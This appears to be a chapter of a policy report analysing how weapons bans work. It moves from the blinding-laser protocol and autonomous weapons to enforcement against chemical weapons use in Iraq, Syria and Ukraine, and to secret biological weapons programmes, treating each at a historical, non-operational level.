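The Vienna conference offers some evidence that a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it. In October 1995, the governments there agreed to ban blinding lasers but deadlocked over landmines, which were already in their arsenals. Mines were also more useful to many of them, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But LCMS had no trained users and no finished doctrine, and the Army had ordered only the first few dozen. If the conference had met five years later, Perry might have had to take the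 weapon away from units that had trained with it.

A ban can also be proposed too early. The Swedish proposals failed while the weapon seemed imaginary, and succeeded only when governments could see the sales leaflet. Even an early ban may not last. Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) describes a declaration of 1899 in which 24 states gave up dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907, when governments tried to renew it, the first aeroplanes had flown and aircraft had begun to look useful, and France, Italy, Japan, Russia and Spain didn't ratify the renewal.

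Timing, revulsion and the fear of proliferation probably explain why the United States changed its mind in 1995. Low military value and legal substitutes better explain why the restraint has lasted. The ban still seems to have made a difference, since the Pentagon cancelled LCMS only five weeks after ordering it, and technical failure wasn't the reason.

### A model for other early bans?

Human Rights Watch treats the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Governments have discussed these weapons under the same convention since 2013. Human Rights Watch argues that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons both offend the public conscience, endanger civilians and are likely to spread to governments and armed groups that ignore the law. It also points out that the protocol didn't hold back useful laser technology,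 such as weapon guidance and eye surgery.

Crootof accepts that the laser ban worked but thinks the reasons it worked don't apply to autonomous weapons. She draws twelve conditions that favour success from earlier bans. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, armies have another way to do the same job, no army has adopted it yet, the prohibition is clear and others can identify violations. Most of the twelve conditions held for blinding lasers, but Crootof finds that only the engagement of campaigners clearly holds for autonomous weapons. Some armies already use weapons that she counts as autonomous, these weapons can react faster than any human, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether a person or a computer chose the target.

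Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons might transform warfare and that blinding lasers would not have, but it argues that this difference makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That may well be true, but the difference also makes governments less willing to accept a ban, which is what Crootof's objection is about.

Her list treats as fixed some things that campaigners can change. In 1988 the US Army's lawyer cited the repeated failure of Swedish proposals as evidence that a ban had no international support, yet states adopted a treaty seven years later. But campaigners changed governments' minds about a weapon with doubtful military value. They would find it much harder to persuade an army to give up a weapon that wins battles, so Crootof is probably right that the laser case is weak evidence about such weapons.

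The narrow wording also had drawbacks. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls it an anomaly that an army may burn an enemy soldier to death with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him. More practically, the exemption for lasers aimed at optics left room for weapons that endanger eyesight. In 1996 Doswald-Beck found it hard to imagine how states could introduce such lasers, since they threaten eyes more than any other laser does. China has since mounted one on its tanks, and other members have no clear grounds under the protocol to object.

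## Raising the price of use: chemical weapons

No one is known to have broken the ban on blinding lasers in a war. Governments have repeatedly broken the ban on chemical weapons, and Iraq did so for five years in a row, yet most armies still have no such weapons. One explanation is that a chemical attack has bad consequences for the attacker, and other governments notice.

### From an attack to a deterrent

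Other governments will be deterred from using chemical weapons only if somebody detects an attack, shows who carried it out and punishes the attacker, and if they expect the same treatment themselves. If, hypothetically, investigators detected 90% of attacks and identified the attacker in 60% of those, and other states punished 30% of the attackers identified, an attacker would have a 16% chance of being punished. Detecting every attack would raise that only to 18%, while punishing 60% of identified attackers would raise it to 32%. In practice, detection has usually been the easiest step.

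A gas attack injures many people at once and leaves traces in blood, soil and spent munitions. Investigators can still miss one if they can't reach the site, or if the gas was chlorine, which disperses quickly and leaves few distinctive traces.

Laboratory tests can identify sarin, a nerve agent, but they can rarely show who fired it. To identify the attacker, investigators need munition fragments, flight records and witnesses, as well as permission to investigate. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that the organisation has a mandate to name attackers only in Syria, and that members would have to decide case by case whether to extend it. In Sudan, where the United States says the government used chemical weapons in 2024, the OPCW has no authority to investigate on its own initiative.

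Attribution is often slow as well.

| Attack | Who named the attacker | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian troops, March 1984 | UN experts, March 1986 | 2 years |
| Khan Shaykhun, Syria, April 2017 | Joint UN and OPCW team, October 2017 | 6 months |
| Douma, Syria, April 2018 | OPCW, January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Kafr Zeita, Syria, October 2016 | OPCW, January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |
| Illinka, Ukraine, September 2024 | Ukraine, November 2026 | 2 years 2 months |

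The finding on Kafr Zeita came 13 months after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose forces carried out the attack. It was too late to influence Assad's conduct, but it may help Syrian courts.

Punishment depends on governments that may need the attacker as an ally or may have no further penalties to threaten. If governments bomb an air base after a sarin attack but only protest after a chlorine attack, the next attacker may conclude that chlorine will be tolerated.

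### Why the main armies didn't use gas in the Second World War

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all had it in the Second, but none used it on a large scale against another's army, although Germany murdered civilians with gas in its extermination camps. The simplest explanation is that each side feared retaliation in kind. Another is that gas wasn't worth the trouble, since the wind can blow it back and masks protect against much of it.

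The political scientist Richard Price thinks these explanations leave out a taboo. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald point to wars in which armies did not use gas even though their enemies could not have retaliated with it, such as the French war in Algeria. American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective. Military staffs often judged gas useful, and the argument about its value never ended.

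Price and Tannenwald also think that deterrence itself needs explaining, because governments went on bombing cities and sinking civilian ships although the enemy could do the same to them. They argue that governments feared retaliation with gas much more because decades of diplomacy had set gas apart from other weapons, partly by accident. In 1899 governments banned gas shells, which did not yet exist, because they thought the ban hardly mattered. After the First World War, the chemical industry and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public into demanding a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state pushed through a complete prohibition, which became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol.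 Armies then never made gas a normal part of their equipment and training, so they were poorly prepared to use it in 1939.

The wartime evidence for deterrence is stronger than this account suggests. Japan used gas many times against Chinese troops, who couldn't retaliate with gas. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gassing Germany and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against it on practical grounds, including the retaliation it would bring. Deterrence may also have played a part in the Pacific. General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, later recalled that the British had opposed using gas on Japan because Germany might have responded by gassing Britain.

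That reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Later that month, Marshall suggested using gas against Japanese strongholds. He accepted that public opinion was an obstacle but thought the government could deal with it. The United States didn't use gas in the three months before Japan surrendered. Since Marshall wanted to use gas, his concern about public opinion is good evidence that the norm mattered, although the atomic bomb soon made the question irrelevant.

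Fear of retaliation probably explains most of the restraint between powers that both had gas, while the taboo helps explain why they were unprepared to use it and why American leaders hesitated at the end. Morrow found that states generally kept the gas rule, which fits either explanation, as do the main violations. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation, which Price and Tannenwald take as a sign that the taboo applied mainly among "civilised" states. But Ethiopia also had no gas to retaliate with, so the attack fits the retaliation explanation too.

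### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931. In 1983 it began using mustard gas on a large scale against Iranian troops, and in 1984 it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. It later told UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 140 tonnes of tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin between 1983 and 1988. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people.

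Other governments knew early on that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iran sent wounded soldiers to European hospitals, and UN experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the attacks that month without saying who was responsible. It named Iraq two years later but imposed no sanctions. The United States wanted to prevent an Iranian victory, so it restored diplomatic relations with Iraq in November 1984 and passed it intelligence during the war. France and the Soviet Union kept selling Iraq weapons.

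Iraq seems to have learned that it could keep using gas, and by 1988 its army was routinely using it to support offensives. Price and Tannenwald still find some strength in the taboo, because Iraq denied the attacks until the last year of the war and then justified them as self-defence. Unlike Germany in the First World War, it never argued that gas was no crueller than shells. This shows that the public argument about gas had changed, but not that the norm restrained Iraq.

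Iraq still had chemical weapons in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove it out of Kuwait, but it didn't use them. The US secretary of state had warned Iraq of severe consequences shortly before the fighting. Fear of those consequences explains Iraq's restraint better than the memory of punishment does, because Iraq had received almost none for using the weapons before.

### Syria from 2012

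Syria was outside the Chemical Weapons Convention when its government began using gas against rebel areas in late 2012. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014. The threat of force had removed most of Syria's chemical arsenal in the middle of a war, whereas nothing comparable had happened to Iraq.

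That autumn, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the Ghouta attack had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and there was a wide public outcry. Attacks over the next five years are evidence against this view. Schneider and Lütkefend, of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019, about 90% of them after Ghouta. They attributed about 98% of the attacks to the government and the rest to Islamic State. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, lists only 222 attacks but attributes nearly the same share to the government. The amount of evidence a researcher requires clearly affects the total, but not the conclusion about who was responsible.

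Most of the later attacks used chlorine. Syria could legally keep chlorine for ordinary uses such as purifying water, but using it as a weapon broke the convention. Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin, so removing the declared stockpile probably saved many lives even though it didn't stop the attacks.

Syria had also kept some sarin, which it used on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. American missiles hit a Syrian air base within days, but a year later government forces used chlorine in Douma. The United States then struck again, with Britain and France. Attacks became rare after that, though the OPCW is still investigating an alleged one from May 2019. The strikes may have helped deter them, but by then the government had recaptured the suburbs of Damascus and had less use for gas.

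Official investigators have attributed only 13 of the attacks, about 4% of Schneider and Lütkefend's total. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for four and Islamic State for two before Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. The OPCW's members then voted to create their own team, which has since attributed six attacks to the government and one to Islamic State. Its latest report found that a government helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on caves near Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people.

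The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government that had survived air strikes. They restored the rights in July 2026 because Syria's new government was cooperating (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

With that cooperation, inspectors have learned how much the old government hid. It claimed in 2013 that it kept chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), but the OPCW now thinks more than 100 may have been involved. In May 2026 its inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (United Nations, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* puts the find at more than 70 rockets and aerial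 bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs by August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Inspection partly worked in Syria. Inspectors had doubted the government's declaration since 2014 because the paperwork was inconsistent, but they couldn't find the hidden weapons while that government was in power. The work is difficult even with a friendly government. In January 2026 a team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious gas cylinders and learned that somebody had removed them in December. Syrian officials said that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has since halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

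### Russia in Ukraine

The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Dutch and German intelligence services concluded in July 2025 that Russian forces were doing this as "standard practice" in Ukraine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *European spy agencies accuse Russia of widespread chemical weapons usage in Ukraine* (2025). They use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that ordinary weapons can kill them. American troops used tear gas in much the same way in Vietnam, before the 1993 convention banned the practice, and their government maintained that the Geneva Protocol allowed it.

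Ukraine has counted about 14,000 incidents of Russia using chemical agents against Ukrainian troops since February 2022, and soldiers needed medical attention after 3,000 of them, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The monthly count peaked at 894 in April 2025 and was about 400 in March 2026, according to T4P's *How Russia Uses Chemical Agents Against Ukrainian Military Personnel*. The total had passed 13,000 by March 2026, so it has grown slowly since.

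These numbers come from one side in the war, and the OPCW has confirmed very few of the incidents. Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog* (2024) reported that in May 2024 the OPCW called both countries' accusations "insufficiently substantiated". That November, OPCW (2024) announced that two independent laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. OPCW (2025) covered samples from three more incidents, and a third report followed that June. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, Russia disputed the record of who had handled the samples and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself.

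None of the three reports named the attacker, because the OPCW had no mandate to do so. Ukraine therefore investigated one attack itself, with technical help from the OPCW. According to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), the investigation found that a small commercial drone dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW found that Ukraine's methods for collecting and handling the evidence met its own standards, but that finding does not confirm who carried out the attack. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026).

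In November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in which troops dropped at least seven gas grenades between September 2024 and January 2025. He is unlikely to appear in a Ukrainian court while the war lasts.

The more serious accusation concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that can kill in high doses. The United States determined in May 2024 that Russia had used it and imposed sanctions, according to FDD (2024). Dutch and German intelligence services agree that Russia used it, but the OPCW has confirmed only the use of CS in its reports. The European Union has also sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops and two military research institutes, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Reports Over 13,300 Russian Chemical Attacks Since 2022*. But Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the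 invasion, so these added little. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop. Use seems to have slowed this year, but there is no evidence linking this to the penalties.

Russia's government denies the allegations, as Iraq's once did, but some of its supporters have published evidence of use, which suggests they don't regard it as shameful. Meduza reported in 2023 that a Kremlin-backed news channel had shown Russian troops using tear gas grenades, and the footage in the Illinka case came from a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

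The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) argues that the norm is eroding and has been enforced inconsistently. That is clearly right about tear gas on the battlefield. But investigators have found no nerve agent on the battlefield in Ukraine, although Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with one in Salisbury in 2018. Russia may be observing the core of the taboo, or it may find grenades dropped by drones more useful and less likely to bring in other countries.

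### Whether other states followed

Iran is the clearest case of a state acquiring chemical weapons because another state broke the norm against them. After joining the convention in 1997, it told the OPCW that it had developed a chemical capability late in the war with Iraq and had since given it up. It was responding to Iraqi gas attacks that nobody else had stopped. Egypt, Libya and Syria also built arsenals in that era. But Egypt had used gas in Yemen in the 1960s and Syria's programme was aimed mainly at Israel, so neither the Egyptian nor the Syrian programme depended on Iraq's example.

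Iraq's attacks also created support for a stronger ban. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol, and negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention three years later. The end of the Cold War probably did more to make agreement possible, but evidence of what gas had done to Iranians and Kurds made the Protocol's lack of inspectors hard to defend.

No government is known to have started a chemical weapons programme because Assad got away with using gas. Islamic State used chlorine and mustard gas in Syria and Iraq, but it did not need his example to do so. The allegations about Sudan are more worrying because they concern the government of a member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If they are true, its leaders acted after years of evidence from Syria that the penalties would be bearable, but nothing public shows that they took this into account.

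The obvious risk in Ukraine is that Ukrainian forces will respond to Russia's chemical attacks with their own. Russia has accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin twice in 2026, according to a Russian state media report, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026). The OPCW has not confirmed this. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW's members that its forces do not use tear gas grenades of any type. If that is accurate, Ukraine has kept the ban despite thousands of Russian breaches. It has a strong reason to keep it, because it depends on weapons from governments that would object to a violation.

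### Stockpiles, suspects and ingredients

In 1989 the director of the CIA said that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons. Eight states later declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of them, about 72,000 tonnes. The ban looks very successful if we judge it by who openly holds the weapons.

The treaty achieved less than the tonnage suggests. Russia and the United States held about 94% of it, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock in 1985, before the treaty existed. The smaller stockpiles are better evidence of the treaty's effect. India had denied having chemical weapons, but in 1997 it declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent, which it then destroyed despite having a hostile neighbour in Pakistan. South Korea also gave up a secret stockpile, although North Korea stayed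 outside the treaty. Both countries had other means of deterrence, but they gave up weapons that their military planners had thought worth keeping.

Of the four states outside the convention, North Korea causes the most concern. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North's stock at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes, and in 2017 assassins killed Kim Jong-un's half-brother in Malaysia with VX, a nerve agent. Outsiders have long suspected that Egypt and Israel kept some capability, but there is little public evidence of what they have now. South Sudan is not seriously suspected of having chemical weapons.

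Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention are suspected of breaking it. The United States accuses Russia and Iran of keeping illegal programmes and Myanmar of failing to declare an old one. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog. The OPCW's head responded that killing anyone with a toxic chemical counts as using a chemical weapon, whatever the chemical's source. Destroying thousands of tonnes of munitions does little to prevent assassinations, because a laboratory can make the tiny amount of poison needed for one.

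Controls on ingredients can affect governments that feel no stigma, just as the loss of suppliers can under the landmine ban. In the 1980s Iraq bought much of what it needed for chemical weapons from Western companies. After UN experts confirmed the attacks, a group of exporting countries began coordinating their export licences in 1985. This arrangement, the Australia Group, now has more than 40 members. Since 2000, the Chemical Weapons Convention has also forbidden its members to sell non-members some of the most important ingredients, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A country with a chemical industry therefore has a commercial reason to join the convention, even if its government doesn't care about the taboo.

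These controls slow a programme down more than they prevent it. Many ingredients have so many ordinary uses that governments can't ban the trade, and chlorine is far too common to control this way. Companies also break the rules. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three firms that had shipped 168 tonnes of isopropanol, which can be used to make sarin, to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the required licences. Convicting suppliers can take a long time. Frans van Anraat, a trader, sold Iraq thiodiglycol in the 1980s, and a Dutch court convicted him only in 2005.

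### How firmly the public holds the taboo

In a democracy, the penalty for using gas depends partly on how voters would react. Surveys usually find that most people oppose chemical weapons, but some respondents may privately support using them and publicly oppose it because they fear what others would think. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) calls these people insincere norm-holders.

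A list experiment can estimate how many people support the use of chemical weapons but hide it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group several uncontroversial statements. The other group sees the same list plus a statement supporting the use of chemical weapons. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on any particular statement. If the average is 2.0 with the shorter list and 2.3 with the longer one, about 30% of people agree with the added statement. If only 15% agree when asked directly, about 15% are hiding their opinion.

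In three such experiments on Americans, Blair and colleagues found that between 10% and 17% misreported their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. The method protects privacy but makes the estimates less precise. With 1,000 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points. The agreement between the three results is therefore more convincing than any single result.

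The finding supports the idea that stigma changes behaviour, because these people hide their views out of fear of disapproval. It also suggests that public opposition could shrink quickly if that fear went away. In an essay published by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), the same researchers warn that private supporters could back a president who favoured chemical weapons, since ballots are secret. They compare this with how the attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened American opposition to torture. Still, a survey about a hypothetical war can't show how people would react to pictures of real victims, which caused outrage in many countries after Ghouta.

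## Secret cheating without inspection: biological weapons

A biological weapons programme may leave no evidence outside the laboratory until somebody uses the weapon or has an accident. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check how it is being used.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement. It argued that inspections would miss some cheats and put its biodefence work and drug companies at risk, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Most other governments thought inspections would still increase confidence that members were complying. A working group of members met in August 2026 with compliance and verification on the agenda again (CBW Events).

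A norm may still limit a weapon even if nobody can check compliance. Governments that mean to comply give up programmes they would otherwise have run, and the rest have to hide theirs, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, buy equipment and test weapons. A government that denies having a weapon also can't threaten anyone with it. But the programme most likely to survive belongs to whichever government is best at keeping secrets, which in the 1970s and 1980s was the Soviet Union.

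### The Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the text the two superpowers negotiated left out the British draft's on-site inspections and its ban on research. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, a few months after the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme.

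The Soviet programme began in 1928 and had been doing badly. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), some Soviet commanders considered closing it in the late 1960s, when nuclear weapons seemed much more useful. Soviet biology was still recovering from the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, wanted money to catch up with Western genetic engineering. He is supposed to have said that the Communist Party would never pay for ten new drugs but would pay for one weapon. He won over Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, and together they got the programme expanded.

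The treaty gave Soviet opponents of the biological weapons programme little help. Because the programme was about to become illegal, it was more secret than the nuclear one, and very few officials knew enough to object to it. The secrecy also hid it from foreign governments.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities altogether, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar figure of nearly 50 institutes and factories, plus five military ones. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and had turned diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

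Some claims about the programme were exaggerated. Leitenberg found no evidence that it ever had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Its bombers could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. Scientists were working on strains that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics, but the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains.

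Because the programme was secret, it couldn't deter anyone. In 1938 a Soviet marshal had announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer a germ attack in kind. His colleagues thought this a blunder even then, and after 1972 the same statement would have admitted a treaty violation. Zilinskas points out that the Soviet Union gave up deterrence but kept the advantage of surprise. Former weapons scientists suggested to him and Leitenberg that the weapons were meant for use against the survivors of a nuclear war or against China's much larger population, though none of them had the clearance to know. If they were right, the treaty ruled out deterrence, the one purpose that didn't require using the weapons, but didn't end plans to use them in war.

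### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

At mandatory briefings, the KGB told staff at the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

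American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by mid-year.

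It is unclear how much the deception mattered. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, call it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing belief in American cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that it may have led to the massive expansion of anthrax work. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that he didn't think it had affected the decision to violate the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work was going on, and the Central Committee papers he obtained contain no mention of the deception. Those papers start in 1986, so they are weak evidence about a decision made 15 years earlier. Both conclusions could be right, since false reports might have increased the orders for anthrax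 without causing the violation.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. Their agencies regularly exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get funding, and officials without other sources couldn't dispute the claims. Inspections would also have let the United States prove that it had stopped. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov might have found another argument, but their doubters would have had some evidence.

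### The Sverdlovsk leak and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, but the treaty gave nobody the right to visit the site, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The army closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan.

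So an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city neither proved the violation nor stopped it. Proof came ten years later, in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme in detail. The American and British governments complained privately in March 1990 and raised the matter up to 15 more times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

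Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and ordered the programme closed. The officials who had run it kept their jobs. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but talks on arranging visits failed in 1996. Foreign aid did open the Biopreparat institutes, which turned to civilian work. The three main military laboratories remained closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin the government went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

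### Did the treaty help the Soviet programme?

A country that breaks a weapons ban gains most when every other country obeys it. Zilinskas thinks part of the appeal of the new weapons was that no other country would know about them or have a defense against them. NATO countries were badly prepared to defend themselves.

However, the treaty did little to remove the Soviet Union's rivals. The United States had given up biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed, largely because its leaders doubted the weapons' military value and had nuclear weapons instead. Soviet officials who believed the KGB briefings also thought they were still keeping up with rivals.

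The treaty probably made the Soviet programme somewhat easier to hide, because a government that had promised never to make biological weapons was harder to accuse. It also gave the Soviet Union's adversaries less reason to spend money on vaccines and detectors, and made it harder for the United States to restart its own programme after Sverdlovsk. That last effect probably did no harm, because American nuclear weapons could already deter a Soviet attack, and a second large programme would have been another possible source of accidents. The treaty probably did not cause the Soviet programme. Without it, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have had the same ambitions and could have made their case more openly.

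### How secrecy slows a programme

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists to find out what had slowed their work. She concludes that materials and equipment are fairly easy to get and that the main obstacle is knowledge that people gain only by doing the work. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview by Hear This Idea, she gives the example of a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare a cell extract for growing poliovirus. He succeeded there but couldn't repeat it at home, and his colleagues suspected a difference in the water.

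Weapons work requires skills that civilian biologists don't have, and experience with one microbe is of little use with another. The Soviet Union staffed Vector, a virus research institute, with leading virologists, but they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American weapons scientists, who had nobody to teach them, said it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents.

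Written instructions aren't enough to reproduce a biological weapon. One Soviet institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent a sample and 400 pages of documents to another institute, which tried for two years to make the weapon and failed. The developers then came to help, but it still took three more years to produce a weapon, and it differed from the original.

Secrecy makes this kind of learning harder. Managers who fear exposure divide the work so that each group knows little about the others, and a scientist with a problem may not know that someone nearby has solved it. They also choose people for their loyalty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that these problems are especially serious in covert programmes. They probably best explain how an unverified ban can slow a government that has decided to break it.

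But the treaty didn't cause all of the delay. Carus (2018), a scholar at the US National Defense University, notes in the presentation *Biological Weapons* that every known programme was highly secret even before the treaty made them illegal. He sees this as a sign of an older taboo, though armies hide most new weapons. The American programme took 20 years even though it was legal. A large state can also succeed despite the inefficiency. The Soviet Union had dozens of institutes and a remote island for open-air tests, so it could waste five years on one weapon and still finish it.

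### Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo

Smaller programmes had less room for mistakes.

| Programme | Bound by the treaty? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Yes, from 1975 | Defectors, foreign pressure and the Soviet collapse, perhaps not completely |
| Iraq | Signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991 | Defeat in war, then UN inspectors |
| South Africa | Yes, from 1975 | The end of apartheid |
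| Aum Shinrikyo | No, because only states can join | Its own failures, then the police |

**Iraq** worked mainly on anthrax and botulinum toxin. Its first scientists were competent but specialized in other fields, such as cancer, and the government later replaced some of them with people it trusted more. The norm did little to cut off Iraq's supplies. In the 1980s an American microbe collection sold it anthrax strains, which was legal because hospitals and vaccine makers also use them. By the 1991 Gulf War Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but these weapons were crude and would probably have destroyed much of the agent on impact.

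Iraq ratified the treaty in 1991 because the ceasefire terms required it. It then hid its programme from UN inspectors for four years, even though they had much stronger powers than any peacetime treaty is likely to provide. The inspectors eventually noticed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to making biological agents, and after a senior official defected that August, it admitted to filling weapons with them.

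**South Africa** was a full member of the Biological Weapons Convention when it began its programme, Project Coast, in 1981. The programme supplied poisons and germs for killing opponents of apartheid, but never produced a weapon for use over a large area. A dentist ran one of its facilities for a time because he was loyal to the head of the programme. The government wound the work down in the early 1990s as it negotiated the end of white rule. It was only after this domestic change that American and British officials pressed for assurances that the knowledge would not spread.

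**Aum Shinrikyo**, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s. Nobody is known to have died in these attacks. The project's leaders knew almost nothing about their chosen microbes, and one of the anthrax strains was a harmless type used in animal vaccines. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 led to police raids that ended its weapons work. Stigma clearly didn't restrain the cult, but a lack of skilled people did, and an organisation that has to hide its work can't easily hire them.

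Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2015 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* concludes that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what sponsors expect. She counts only the American and Soviet programmes as successes, and limited ones. Her findings are more reassuring about cults and small states than about large states, since the Soviet Union learned to make these weapons in secret, and AI may eventually make some of the missing knowledge easier to get.

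### Whether programmes became fewer after 1972

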